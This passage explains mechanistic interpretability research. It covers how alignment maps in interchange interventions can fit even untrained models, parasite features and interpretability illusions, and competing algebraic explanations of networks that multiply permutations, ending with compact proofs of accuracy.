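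On indirect object identification, pairs of models from the same family had average scores of 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for Pythia, compared with 0.13 for pairs from different families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If the similarity within families holds up, researchers could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the result to a large one. But models in a family also share their training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar even if they use different algorithms.

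The last experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. The score was 0.48 across all tokens and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar. The overall score is hard to interpret because it is about the same as the score between sorting algorithms known to differ.

Sun and Toneva also prove upper and lower bounds on the difference between two interpretations, based on how similar the networks' activations are. The upper bound is looser for vague interpretations, which many different networks can implement. For example, an interpretation that specifies only the outputs fits every network that produces them. The definition also depends on which alignment maps researchers allow between neurons and variables. If they allow every possible map, the definition no longer distinguishes between interpretations,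 because Sutter and colleagues have proved that, under mild assumptions, any algorithm can then be aligned with any network.

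## Untrained language models that pass the test

The theorem about unrestricted alignment maps matters in practice because researchers can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues found them even for untrained language models with random weights. These models could not do the task, yet they scored 100% when the researchers swapped their internal states.

### Who gets the mango

The task was again indirect object identification. The right name after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" is "Juana".

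The names come in the order ABBA if the second person named (B) gives something to the first (A), as here, and ABAB if A gives something to B. The proposed algorithm stores only whether the order is ABAB, and answers B if it is and A if it isn't.

Suppose the base is the mango text and the source is a text in which Omar and Paula find something and Omar gives it to Paula, which has the order ABAB. If we replace the base's stored order with the source's, the answer should change from "Juana" to "Kristi". The researchers compared only the two names in the base text, so guessing would score 50%.

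They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, swapping states in the middle layer. Some of their alignment maps were linear, like the rotations in the original alignment search. The non-linear maps were small neural networks in which every step can be undone. Such a map turns the layer's activations into new coordinates. They replaced half of these coordinates with those from the source, ran the map backwards and let the language model finish its computation. They trained each map on a million swaps.

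With non-linear maps, the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) was perfect for untrained models of every size. After training, only the two larger models could do the task. The algorithm could still be aligned with the two smaller ones, but less accurately than before training. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late in training the small models' activations become too similar for the map to distinguish easily.

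The largest model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The researchers repeated the experiment on five versions of this model trained from different random seeds. They could not align one version even with a non-linear map, although it had learned the task, and they attributed this to poor training of the map.

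An untrained model cannot supply the right answers, so they must come from the map. The map is trained on the name the algorithm gives as its answer after each swap, and it learns to produce activations that make the random layers above it favour that name.

We can catch this by using the same text as base and source. The swap then changes nothing, whatever the map, so the model gives its ordinary answer, which is often wrong for an untrained model. The definition of abstraction that Sutter and colleagues use requires the network and the algorithm to agree on ordinary inputs, so these models do not meet it. They still get a perfect score because randomly drawn swaps almost never pair a text with itself.

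This check is no help with networks that do solve their task, and flexible maps fail there too. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to compute

(x1 = x2 and x3 = x4) or (x3 = x4 and x5 = x6)

One algorithm stores the values of the two brackets. A second algorithm stores whether x3 = x4 and whether at least one of the other two pairs matches, and returns true only if both hold. The two algorithms always give the same output. The researchers trained one network to store the first algorithm's values in its second layer, and another to store the second algorithm's values there.

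| Algorithm the network was trained to use | IIA of that algorithm, linear map | IIA of the other algorithm, linear map | IIA of both, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two brackets | about 1 | about 0.75 | almost 1 |
| x3 = x4, and either other pair | about 1 | about 0.65 | about 1 |

Linear maps distinguish the algorithm that the researchers put into the network from the other one, but non-linear maps do not. A network could in principle store the values of both algorithms, but then the linear maps should have found both.

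On the equality task from the earlier swapping experiments, networks with random weights reached an IIA above 80% with the most complex map. Again, as the networks were trained, simpler maps reached a similar IIA.

### Five assumptions and an answer book

The theorem explains why such maps can exist for networks that solve their task. It has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts and digital images can.
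- No two inputs produce exactly the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

If these conditions hold, then for any algorithm that solves the same task, there is a reversible map under which every swap between real inputs has the effect the algorithm predicts.

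A two-neuron layer and two texts are enough to show the idea. We number the texts 1 and 2, and let the map turn the activations for text 1 into the coordinates (1, 1) and those for text 2 into (2, 2). We then declare that the first coordinate stands for the order of the names, which is defensible because the number identifies the text and the text determines the order.

| Coordinates | Where they come from | Algorithm's answer | Activations the map returns |
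|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Text 1: Juana and Kristi, order ABBA | Juana | the original ones |
| (2, 2) | Text 2: Omar and Paula, order ABAB | Paula | the original ones |
| (2, 1) | Text 1 with the order from text 2 | Kristi | any unused ones that lead to "Kristi" |
| (1, 2) | Text 2 with the order from text 1 | Omar | any unused ones that lead to "Omar" |

Without a swap, the map returns the original activations, and the network answers correctly because it solves the task. No real text has the coordinates (2, 1) or (1, 2), so we can choose which activations they map back to. The third assumption guarantees that suitable activations exist. Tiny changes to them don't change the answer, so there are infinitely many to choose from, and each mixed pair can have its own, which keeps the map reversible. The full proof repeats this layer by layer.

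Nothing in the table depends on how the network works. For a different algorithm, we would put different answers in the last two rows. The map contains the answer the algorithm predicts for each swap, so we have to know those predictions before we can write it.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with randomly drawn weights keeps all inputs distinct with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also found no collisions among 1.28 million inputs to a trained equality network. The third assumption can fail, because some language models can never rank certain tokens first.

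The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn the map from data. For the algorithm that copies x1 in the equality task, the learned map never rose above an IIA of 0.55 on its 1.28 million training swaps. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps scored over 0.99 on them, apparently because it could memorise that many answers but not 1.28 million.

The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because its fifth assumption excludes them. Their scores are separate evidence that a map can learn to do much of the computation itself.

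### What a rock computes

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988. On an early view, a physical system implements a computation if we can match its states to the computation's states so that the two sequences correspond. Putnam argued that this view makes implementation trivial, because ordinary objects would then implement every finite automaton (a machine that moves between a fixed number of states).

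Suppose an automaton passes through the states A, B and A. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its state at noon A, its state a minute later B, and its state a minute after that A. Under this labeling, the rock goes through the same sequence of states as the automaton, and in that sense "runs" it.

David Chalmers replied that a system implements a computation only if the computation's state has several components, each component corresponds to a part of the system, and the parts affect one another as the components do. The rock fails because the labels record only what did happen, without showing that changing one part would have changed the next state in the right way.

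Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, read Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger triviality argument. The answer-book map provides separate components, and changing one has the predicted effect. But these components are coordinates that the map creates, and the proof would fail if they had to be actual neurons.

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation in two steps. First, we may redescribe the system in new variables, using any translation from a permitted class. Then we group those variables into the variables of the algorithm. Whether a system implements an algorithm therefore depends on which translations we permit.

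A circuit for the equality task illustrates the difficulty. One unit computes whether the first pair matches (*left*). A second unit computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. No unit computes whether the second pair matches (*right*), but we can recover *right* because it is true exactly when *left* and the final answer agree. After this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares *left* with *right*.

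The matching interventions on the circuit are odd, though. To match setting "left" to true in the algorithm, we have to fix the first unit at true and also rebuild the second unit so that it depends only on the second pair. Many people would deny that this circuit uses the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept a minimal definition of implementation that allows even unrestricted translations, because such translations guarantee control over the system in principle. They think the intuition that something is missing is about explanation. For example, a child might solve the equality task with shapes and faces. If we explain this by saying that the child compares two relations, we expect the child to succeed with arrows too, whereas an answer book would give us no reason to expect that.

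That position is consistent, but it leaves open which maps to trust. If every capable network implements every algorithm for its task, knowing that a network implements an algorithm no longer answers the question people usually have in mind. Geiger, Harding and Icard also report that the maps were very hard to find and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true of the algorithm that copies x1, but these networks did learn maps for the other two equality algorithms and for the mango task.

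### Allowing only linear maps

Most researchers restrict the maps to linear ones. They usually justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. A rotation can align a linear subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin, with a few coordinate axes. A stricter hypothesis holds that individual neurons encode the information, and a looser one allows the encoding to take any shape.

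The restriction has worked well in experiments so far. Linear maps distinguished trained from untrained Pythia models and identified the right algorithm in the networks with six inputs. But a network need not store its variables linearly. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues studied small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in an "onion", where a vector's direction gives the symbol and its length gives the position. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe this example but know of no comparable case in a large pretrained language model, where even the more complicated features found so far fit in linear subspaces of several dimensions.

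Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network uses, but if we allow any map, we will find variables that it doesn't use. There is no principled way to choose a restriction between the two.

They lean towards the linear hypothesis because the scores of linear maps follow the Pythia model's progress on the task, but they admit they cannot turn this intuition into an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

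### A unit that is always zero

Linear maps have a weakness of their own, which Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call an interpretability illusion. Their smallest example is a network that outputs its input, x, and has three hidden units:

- The first unit holds x, but the output ignores it.
- The second unit is always 0, and the output gives it a weight of 2.
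- The third unit holds x, and the output gives it a weight of 1.

Only the third unit carries x to the output. With 1 as the base and 3 as the source, the first two units sum to 1 in the base and 3 in the source. Swapping the direction that weights these two units equally adds the difference of 2 in equal shares, so they change from 1 and 0 to 2 and 1. The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, exactly as if we had swapped the third unit, so a researcher would conclude that the first two units carry x.

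The first unit only distinguishes the two inputs, and the second only provides a way to change the output. They are normally unconnected, but the swap connects them by changing both at once.

If we copy both units completely from the source, they hold 3 and 0, and the output stays at 1. Copying part of the units' state therefore has a larger effect than copying all of it, which should make us suspicious. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points to the same pattern in the language-model results of Makelov and colleagues. On the indirect object task, swapping the illusory direction in one layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while swapping the layer's whole state scored −8% on the same measure. But swapping the direction that Makelov and colleagues had accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at its location, so this comparison alone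 cannot establish whether a direction is illusory.

Makelov and colleagues propose a more direct check, which is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeat the swap. In the small network, that leaves only the second unit, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. If most of the effect remained, that would be evidence against an illusion.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. (Atticus Geiger, one of the inventors of alignment search, is an author of both the original paper and the reply.) The main objection, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, is that a direction an earlier layer really uses to represent something need not align exactly with what later layers read. Later layers may ignore part of such a direction, so having an ignored part does not make a direction an illusion.

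The objection is valid against anyone who treats an ignored part as proof. But it does not apply to the three-unit network, because the second unit is 0 on every input and so cannot be part of how the network normally works.

### The woman next to the counter are

Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue that the problem doesn't depend on ignored or inactive directions. They searched Pythia-1b for a rule that no competent model of English should have: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "the man next to the counter" would continue with "is", and "the woman next to the counter" with "are". They found a linear map under which swaps had the effects they would have if the model followed the rule.

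In a simplified version, suppose one direction in the activations records gender, with −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Another controls the verb, which is singular when the value is negative and plural when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so both have a verb value of −1. We choose gender and "verb minus gender" as our coordinates, instead of gender and verb, and swap only gender.

| | Gender | Verb minus gender | Verb |
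|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "the man" | −1 | 0 | −1 (singular) |
| Source: "the woman" | 1 | −2 | −1 (singular) |
| Base after swapping gender | 1 | 0 | 1 (plural) |

Since we hold "verb minus gender" at 0, raising gender from −1 to 1 also raises verb from −1 to 1. The link between gender and verb comes entirely from our choice of coordinates. The paper calls the result a parasite feature and proves that an invertible linear map can join two unrelated directions in this way if one separates the inputs cleanly enough and the other controls the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can do the same.

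Swapping a text with itself exposes this case, because the model still continues "the woman next to the counter" with "is". It would not expose the next case, in which the model can do the task.

Llama-3.1-8b adds two-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy. A plausible algorithm adds the ones, adds the tens, and stores whether to carry a 1. If the model works this way, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with that of 18 + 11, which has none, should lower the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers could not find the carry with rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found it with a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates.

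They then moved the model's state within those two dimensions and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular one. In the same test on ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. They could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense if the model is storing a carried 1.

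Finally, removing the two dimensions altogether lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. So the model hardly needs these dimensions to add, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Together, the results make a good case that this "carry" is not the one the model uses.

The account's weak point is its definition of a parasitic feature. A feature is parasitic if its two directions are causally unrelated in the model, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot define "causally unrelated" precisely. We know from English that gender and verb number should be unrelated, but with an unfamiliar variable we would need to know a good deal about the mechanism to tell whether the two directions are related.

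### Random copies and new names

Another remedy is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights, as researchers did with saliency maps in 2018, and to trust only the difference between the two scores. With non-linear maps, this control correctly shows that the perfect score is uninformative, because the trained Pythia model and its untrained copy both score about 100%. With linear maps, the trained model scores much higher than the copy.

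Comparing a trained model with a copy that has random weights is less useful for detecting parasite features. A parasite feature needs a direction that reliably changes the output, such as one for verb number, and the random copy has not learned such a direction. The trained model would therefore probably score higher on the test than its copy, even though the feature is spurious. The comparison also can't show which of two algorithms a trained network uses.

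Geiger, Harding and Icard put more weight on generalisation, and the mango task provides some support for this. The main experiment tested the map on new sentences, but with names it had seen in training. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested with no names in common, they could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model with any map they tried. In the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear map fairly well. The map for the untrained model had evidently learned which activations lead to which names.

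This remedy has limits. In the equality task, the objects are random lists of numbers, so practically every object in the test set is new, yet untrained networks still scored above 80%. The networks with six inputs were also tested on new objects, and the non-linear maps still fitted the wrong algorithm almost perfectly. A map can learn a general rule for comparing lists of numbers, just as a network can, and it will then generalise for reasons unrelated to the network.

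A stronger requirement is that the explanation should predict something about the network that was not used to fit the map. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in this direction by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task, for example when a price was in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. A lookup table fitted to one currency would give no basis for predicting how the model handles another.

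### Charging for the map

The last remedy is to count the map as part of the explanation and prefer simpler explanations. This would penalise the untrained Pythia models, which needed more complex maps than the trained one. We could report the IIA for maps of increasing complexity, rather than a single score, to see how complex the map must be before the IIA rises.

Researchers have had the same debate about probes. A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, so they tried limiting what probes could memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring the probe's description length. Sutter and colleagues say that debate was never settled, and they don't offer an answer for alignment maps. Researchers still have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies adding a layer, and the number of layers is only a rough measure of how much computation a map does.

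Such a penalty would also do little against parasite features. Once the rotation is in place, the adjustment that produced the false carry in Llama is a two-by-two table, so it adds only four numbers to the description. The researchers found the problem by checking where real inputs lay in those two dimensions and whether the model could add without them.

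## Networks that multiply permutations: three algebraic explanations and a proof test

An alignment map that researchers fit to a network's outputs can end up performing part of the computation itself. One way to avoid this is to state an explanation in terms of the weights and use it to prove how often the network is right. Researchers tried this on small networks that multiply permutations, after three teams had each explained the networks in a different way.

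A permutation is a rearrangement of objects, and we multiply two permutations by carrying out one after the other. The order matters. If we swap the first two letters of ABC and then the last two, we get BAC and then BCA. If we swap the last two letters and then the first two, we get ACB and then CAB. Below, xy means carrying out y and then x.

Five objects have 120 permutations, which makes 14,400 pairs to multiply. The network receives a pair, x and y, and gives every permutation z a score. Its answer is the z with the highest score. The networks have one hidden layer, usually of 128 neurons. Each neuron has a left number for every x, a right number for every y and an output weight for every z, and

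score(z) = bias(z) + Σ output weight(z) × ReLU[left number(x) + right number(y)]

where the sum runs over the neurons and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. An explanation has to say what these numbers stand for and why they lead to the right product.

### Adding on a clock

Adding hours on a clock is an easier version of the same problem. For example, nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. The hours form a group, and so do the permutations. A group is a collection of things we can combine, in which one member changes nothing, every member has an opposite that undoes it, and the placement of brackets doesn't matter.

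A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. On a 12-hour clock, hour a can be represented by the matrix that rotates the plane by 30a degrees. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers trained on this kind of addition turn it into rotation about a circle. To add hours a and b on our clock, such a network would give each hour c the score cos(30° × (a + b − c)). The right hour scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. Because this lead is small, the networks add the scores from several rotations of different speeds. With a second rotation that turns five times as fast, the right hour scores 2 and no other hour scores more than 1.

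This is the "clock" method, but some networks use a "pizza" method instead. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the clock method multiplies the coordinates of the two points on the circle, while the pizza method only adds them. For the hours 2 and 4, the sum points toward 3, and doubling that angle gives 6. For 3 and 9, the sum is zero and has no direction, so the network needs a rotation of another speed to handle that pair.

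Earlier work had confirmed the doubling by trying every input, without explaining how the neurons do it. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that each neuron computes the area of one rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate an integral equal to ⅔cos(k(a + b − c)), where k is the speed of the rotation. The integral is largest for the correct c. This let them calculate an upper limit on the approximation error from the weights alone.

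### Multiplying matrices

Permutations have representations too. If we label the corners of an equilateral triangle 1, 2 and 3, every permutation of the corners is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, so it has a 2 × 2 matrix. For five objects, the matching figure has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions, and each permutation has a 4 × 4 matrix. A much simpler representation, the sign, assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. The 4 × 4 representation and the sign are both irreducible, meaning they do not split into smaller representations. The permutations of five objects have seven irreducible representations.

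Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply such matrices. In their account, a network looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and scores each z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹). Here z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If z is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. With the 4 × 4 matrices, the right answer scores 4 and no other answer scores more than 2.

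They examined one network closely. Its left and right numbers varied in only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 matrices and one for the sign. Of its 128 neurons, 119 worked with the 4 × 4 matrices, seven worked with the sign, and two were always off. Only 11.3% of the variation in the 119 neurons matched the entries of ρ(xy), but removing that part raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 of a network that gives every answer the same score. Removing the parts that matched ρ(x) or ρ(y) alone made no difference.

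Networks trained on six other groups showed the same pattern, although which representations they used varied with the random starting weights. There is strong evidence that the matrices' entries matter, but it is not obvious how the neurons could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, since each neuron only adds its left and right numbers and applies ReLU. Chughtai and colleagues worked out this step only for one-dimensional representations such as the sign.

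### Sorting permutations by where they send one object

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same task with the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. On a 12-hour clock, the hours 0, 3, 6 and 9 form a subgroup, because adding any two of them gives one of the four. Shifting all four by one hour gives 1, 4, 7 and 10, and shifting them by two hours gives 2, 5, 8 and 11. These three sets are the subgroup's cosets.

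The 24 permutations of five objects that leave the first object in place form a subgroup. Each coset of one kind contains the permutations that send place 1 to a particular place, and each coset of the other kind contains those that send a particular place to place 1.

Suppose a neuron tests whether xy sends place 1 to place 5. First y sends place 1 to some place j, and then x must send j to 5. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron with values like these:

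| Place j | Left number if x sends j to 5 | Right number if y sends 1 to j |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The two numbers cancel exactly when xy sends 1 to 5. If y sends 1 to 2 and x sends 1 to 5, the sum is 2, so the neuron is active, which means xy does not send 1 to 5. The neuron's output weights then raise the scores of all the permutations that don't send 1 to 5. If x sends 4 to 5 instead, the sum is −4 and ReLU turns it into 0, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect this case. There are 25 tests of this form, one for each pair of starting place and destination, and together their results identify the product.

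Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks to multiply permutations of five objects and 100 to multiply permutations of six, then searched every subgroup for the one that best fitted each neuron. Almost every neuron was nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks for five objects.

They also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well. For example, the trace in the four-dimensional representation equals the number of places that xy and z send to the same destination, minus one. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces the scores that the matrix explanation predicts. They found no sign of the 4 × 4 matrices or their multiplication.

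Stander and colleagues tested their explanation by altering the networks in several ways. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated these interventions on networks that add on a 53-hour clock. Because 53 is prime, that group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only 0, so those networks cannot use the coset method.

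| Change to the network | Accuracy, five objects | Accuracy, 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right numbers | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centred on 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

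Every change has an effect in the same direction in both columns, so passing these tests is weak evidence for cosets. The comparison is a little less clean because clock networks may do something similar to the coset method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both clock and pizza networks in terms of approximate cosets. For example, in one pizza network for a 59-hour clock, a neuron that responds strongly to a number *a* also responds strongly to *a* + 4 and *a* − 4.

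Wu and colleagues also found the coset explanation incomplete. Many choices of left and right numbers cancel when they should, but some of them also leave the sum close to zero when they should not, which would make the network unreliable. The explanation does not cover how the network avoids such choices. It also omits the bias and accounts for little about the output weights.

### Corners that trade places

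Wu and colleagues' own explanation starts from a set of vectors that a representation permutes. The corners of the triangle are such a set, because each of the six matrices maps every corner to a corner. The five corners in four dimensions are another.

In their account, the neurons form circuits. Each circuit has one representation ρ, one set of vectors B that ρ permutes, and one fixed vector a. It has a neuron for every pair of vectors b and b′ from B, including pairs in which both are the same. Up to scaling, that neuron has

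- the left number b·ρ(x)a
- the right number −a·ρ(y)b′
- the output weight −b·ρ(z)b′

where the dot means multiplying matching entries of two vectors and adding the products. The circuit's contribution to the score of z is therefore

f(z) = −Σ (b·ρ(z)b′) × ReLU[b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′]

with the sum running over all pairs b, b′.

This formula seems to depend on x, y and z separately, but a change of variables shows otherwise. Let c = ρ(x⁻¹)b and c′ = ρ(y)b′. The matrices only rotate and reflect, so b·ρ(x)a = c·a. We also have b = ρ(x)c and b′ = ρ(y⁻¹)c′, which gives b·ρ(z)b′ = c·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′. Because ρ only permutes the vectors in B, c and c′ run through all the same pairs as b and b′, in a different order. So

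f(z) = −Σ (c·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′) × ReLU[a·(c − c′)]

Now x, y and z appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹. If z is the correct product xy, this combination equals x⁻¹xyy⁻¹, the permutation that changes nothing.

The triangle shows why the correct answer gets the highest score. If the corner vectors have length 1, the dot product of two different corners is −½. If a has dot products 1, 0 and −1 with corners 1, 2 and 3, the ReLU output is positive for only three pairs of corners.

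| c and c′ | ReLU | c·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′ for the right answer | The same if x⁻¹zy⁻¹ swaps corners 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners 1 and 2 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Corners 1 and 3 | 2 | −½ | −½ |
| Corners 2 and 3 | 1 | −½ | 1 |
| Score | | 2 | ½ |

For the right answer, every pair that counts consists of two different corners. Their dot product is as low as possible, and the minus sign turns this into a high score. For a wrong answer, the matrix can move a corner onto its partner, which raises the dot product to 1 and lowers the score. The right answer scores 2, two wrong answers score ½, and the other three score −1. The right answer's lead of 1.5 is the same for all 36 pairs of permutations of three objects.

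The formula explains both earlier findings. The left number b·ρ(x)a is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x), as Chughtai and colleagues found. It also equals a·ρ(x⁻¹)b, which depends only on where x⁻¹ sends b, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that a list of numbers has both properties exactly when it has this form. Neither earlier explanation specified how the left, right and output numbers of different neurons fit together. The bias, which the coset explanation omits, cancels an unwanted term in a separate, simpler circuit for the sign.

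The permutations of five objects have two four-dimensional representations, and the formula also explains why the networks in the 2023 experiments learned one much more often than the other. The smallest set of vectors permuted by the one learned more often has five members, so a complete circuit needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. The other needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons. The six-dimensional representation would need 400 neurons, and none of the 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained learned it.

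### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Running a network on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with less work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a test of explanations. They write a program that takes a network's weights and calculates a minimum accuracy that the network is certain to reach. A record of the program's steps is a proof, so a faster program gives a shorter proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the test can grade any explanation of a mechanism for accuracy and simplicity, however researchers found it.

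Gross and colleagues first tried the proof test on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has a single attention head, which attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one and copies what it attends to. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs.

| What the proof uses | Average accuracy proved | Operations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
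| Every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| The split into attending, copying and a direct path | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Most of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The proof in the middle row shows that if a network is correct on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on related inputs with four. The shorter proofs simplify more of the network and use worst-case bounds for whatever the explanation leaves out. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was usually better for networks that matched the simplified description more closely.

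Worst-case assumptions can also make a proof useless. One important matrix is a product of several others and can be approximated very simply with little error. But when the researchers approximated each factor separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large. The bound was also too large to be useful for the chain of ten parts that each double their input, but there the errors really did add up.

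Wu and colleagues' program for the permuted vectors works as follows:

1. Take a list that labels each neuron with a representation and a pair of vectors. Check that ρ really permutes the vectors and that all the neurons in a circuit share the same a.
2. Build an idealised network whose weights follow the formula exactly.
3. Calculate its margin, the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer. The formula guarantees the same margin for every pair x, y, so one run is enough.
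4. For each pair, calculate a limit on how much of this lead the real network could lose by departing from the ideal.
5. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the limit.

In the triangle example, the margin is 1.5. Suppose the real network's scores for some pair can differ from their ideal values by at most 0.4. The right answer then scores at least 1.6 and every other answer at most 0.9, so the network must be right. If the scores could be off by 0.9, the right answer might score 1.1 and a wrong one 1.4. The program then doesn't count the pair, even if the network gets it right. If 27 of the 36 pairs pass, the program has proved an accuracy of at least 75%.

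Incorrect labels cannot raise the bound above the true accuracy. If they are wrong, either the check in the first step fails or the idealised network matches the real one poorly, and the bound falls.

In step 4, the program saves time by multiplying the size of the weight differences by the size of the activations, instead of calculating all 120 scores for each pair. This gives a conservative bound.

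### A hundred networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on 40% of the pairs for five objects and ran three programs on each.

| Program | Average accuracy proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Permuted vectors, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Permuted vectors, the 55 networks that fit the explanation | 91.7% | not given separately |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |

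The permuted-vector program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and ran about three times as fast as checking every input, not counting the time to find the labels. Its bounds clustered near 100% and near 0%. We would expect this because the margin is the same for every pair, so a network that departs too far from the ideal tends to fail on nearly all pairs at once.

Wu and colleagues found two common faults in the networks with low bounds. In some networks, the vector a varied from neuron to neuron, so x and y remain inside the ReLU and the change of variables fails. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, so training had probably found a poorer solution. In other networks, some pairs of vectors had no neuron, so the sum was incomplete. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the pizza networks approximate an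 integral. The two faults affected 45 networks in total, and the averages in the table imply that the program proved almost nothing about any of them.

All 100 networks had neurons that matched a single representation and were constant on cosets. Anyone who tested only for those properties would have concluded that the networks all worked the same way. Wu and colleagues say they found the gaps in their own explanation by trying and failing to prove the networks' accuracy.

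Replacing all the weights with the idealised ones lowered the loss in each of the 55 networks that fit, so the parts that the formula leaves out seem to be noise.

### What a low bound means

A bound of 0% does not show that an explanation is false. The coset explanation's claims about the neurons are true in all these networks, but to turn it into a program, Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst case wherever the explanation left something unspecified. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary, so another researcher might find a better proof from the same explanation. So far, nobody has used cosets alone to guarantee that one of these networks works.

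High bounds are easier to interpret. A high bound requires the real weights to be close enough to the formula to preserve its margin, so it tests the network's parts as well as its answers. But it doesn't determine how we should describe the formula. Wu and colleagues give a second reading, in which each circuit separates the identity matrix from the matrices of all other permutations. Both readings use the same weights and would get the same bound, so choosing between them is part of the wider problem of non-unique explanations.

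Wu and colleagues also adapted their method to bound the loss, which, unlike accuracy, depends on how confident a network is, but they got no meaningful results. They also had less success with other groups. The explanation failed to fit 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects, and 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects.

The amount of computation is a further obstacle. The permuted-vector program avoids calculating every score, but it still goes through every pair. Ten objects have 3.6 million permutations, which makes 13 trillion pairs. Wu and colleagues derive a limit that doesn't require going through the pairs, but it is looser and so would prove less. Nobody could list all the inputs to a language model.

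### More algebra

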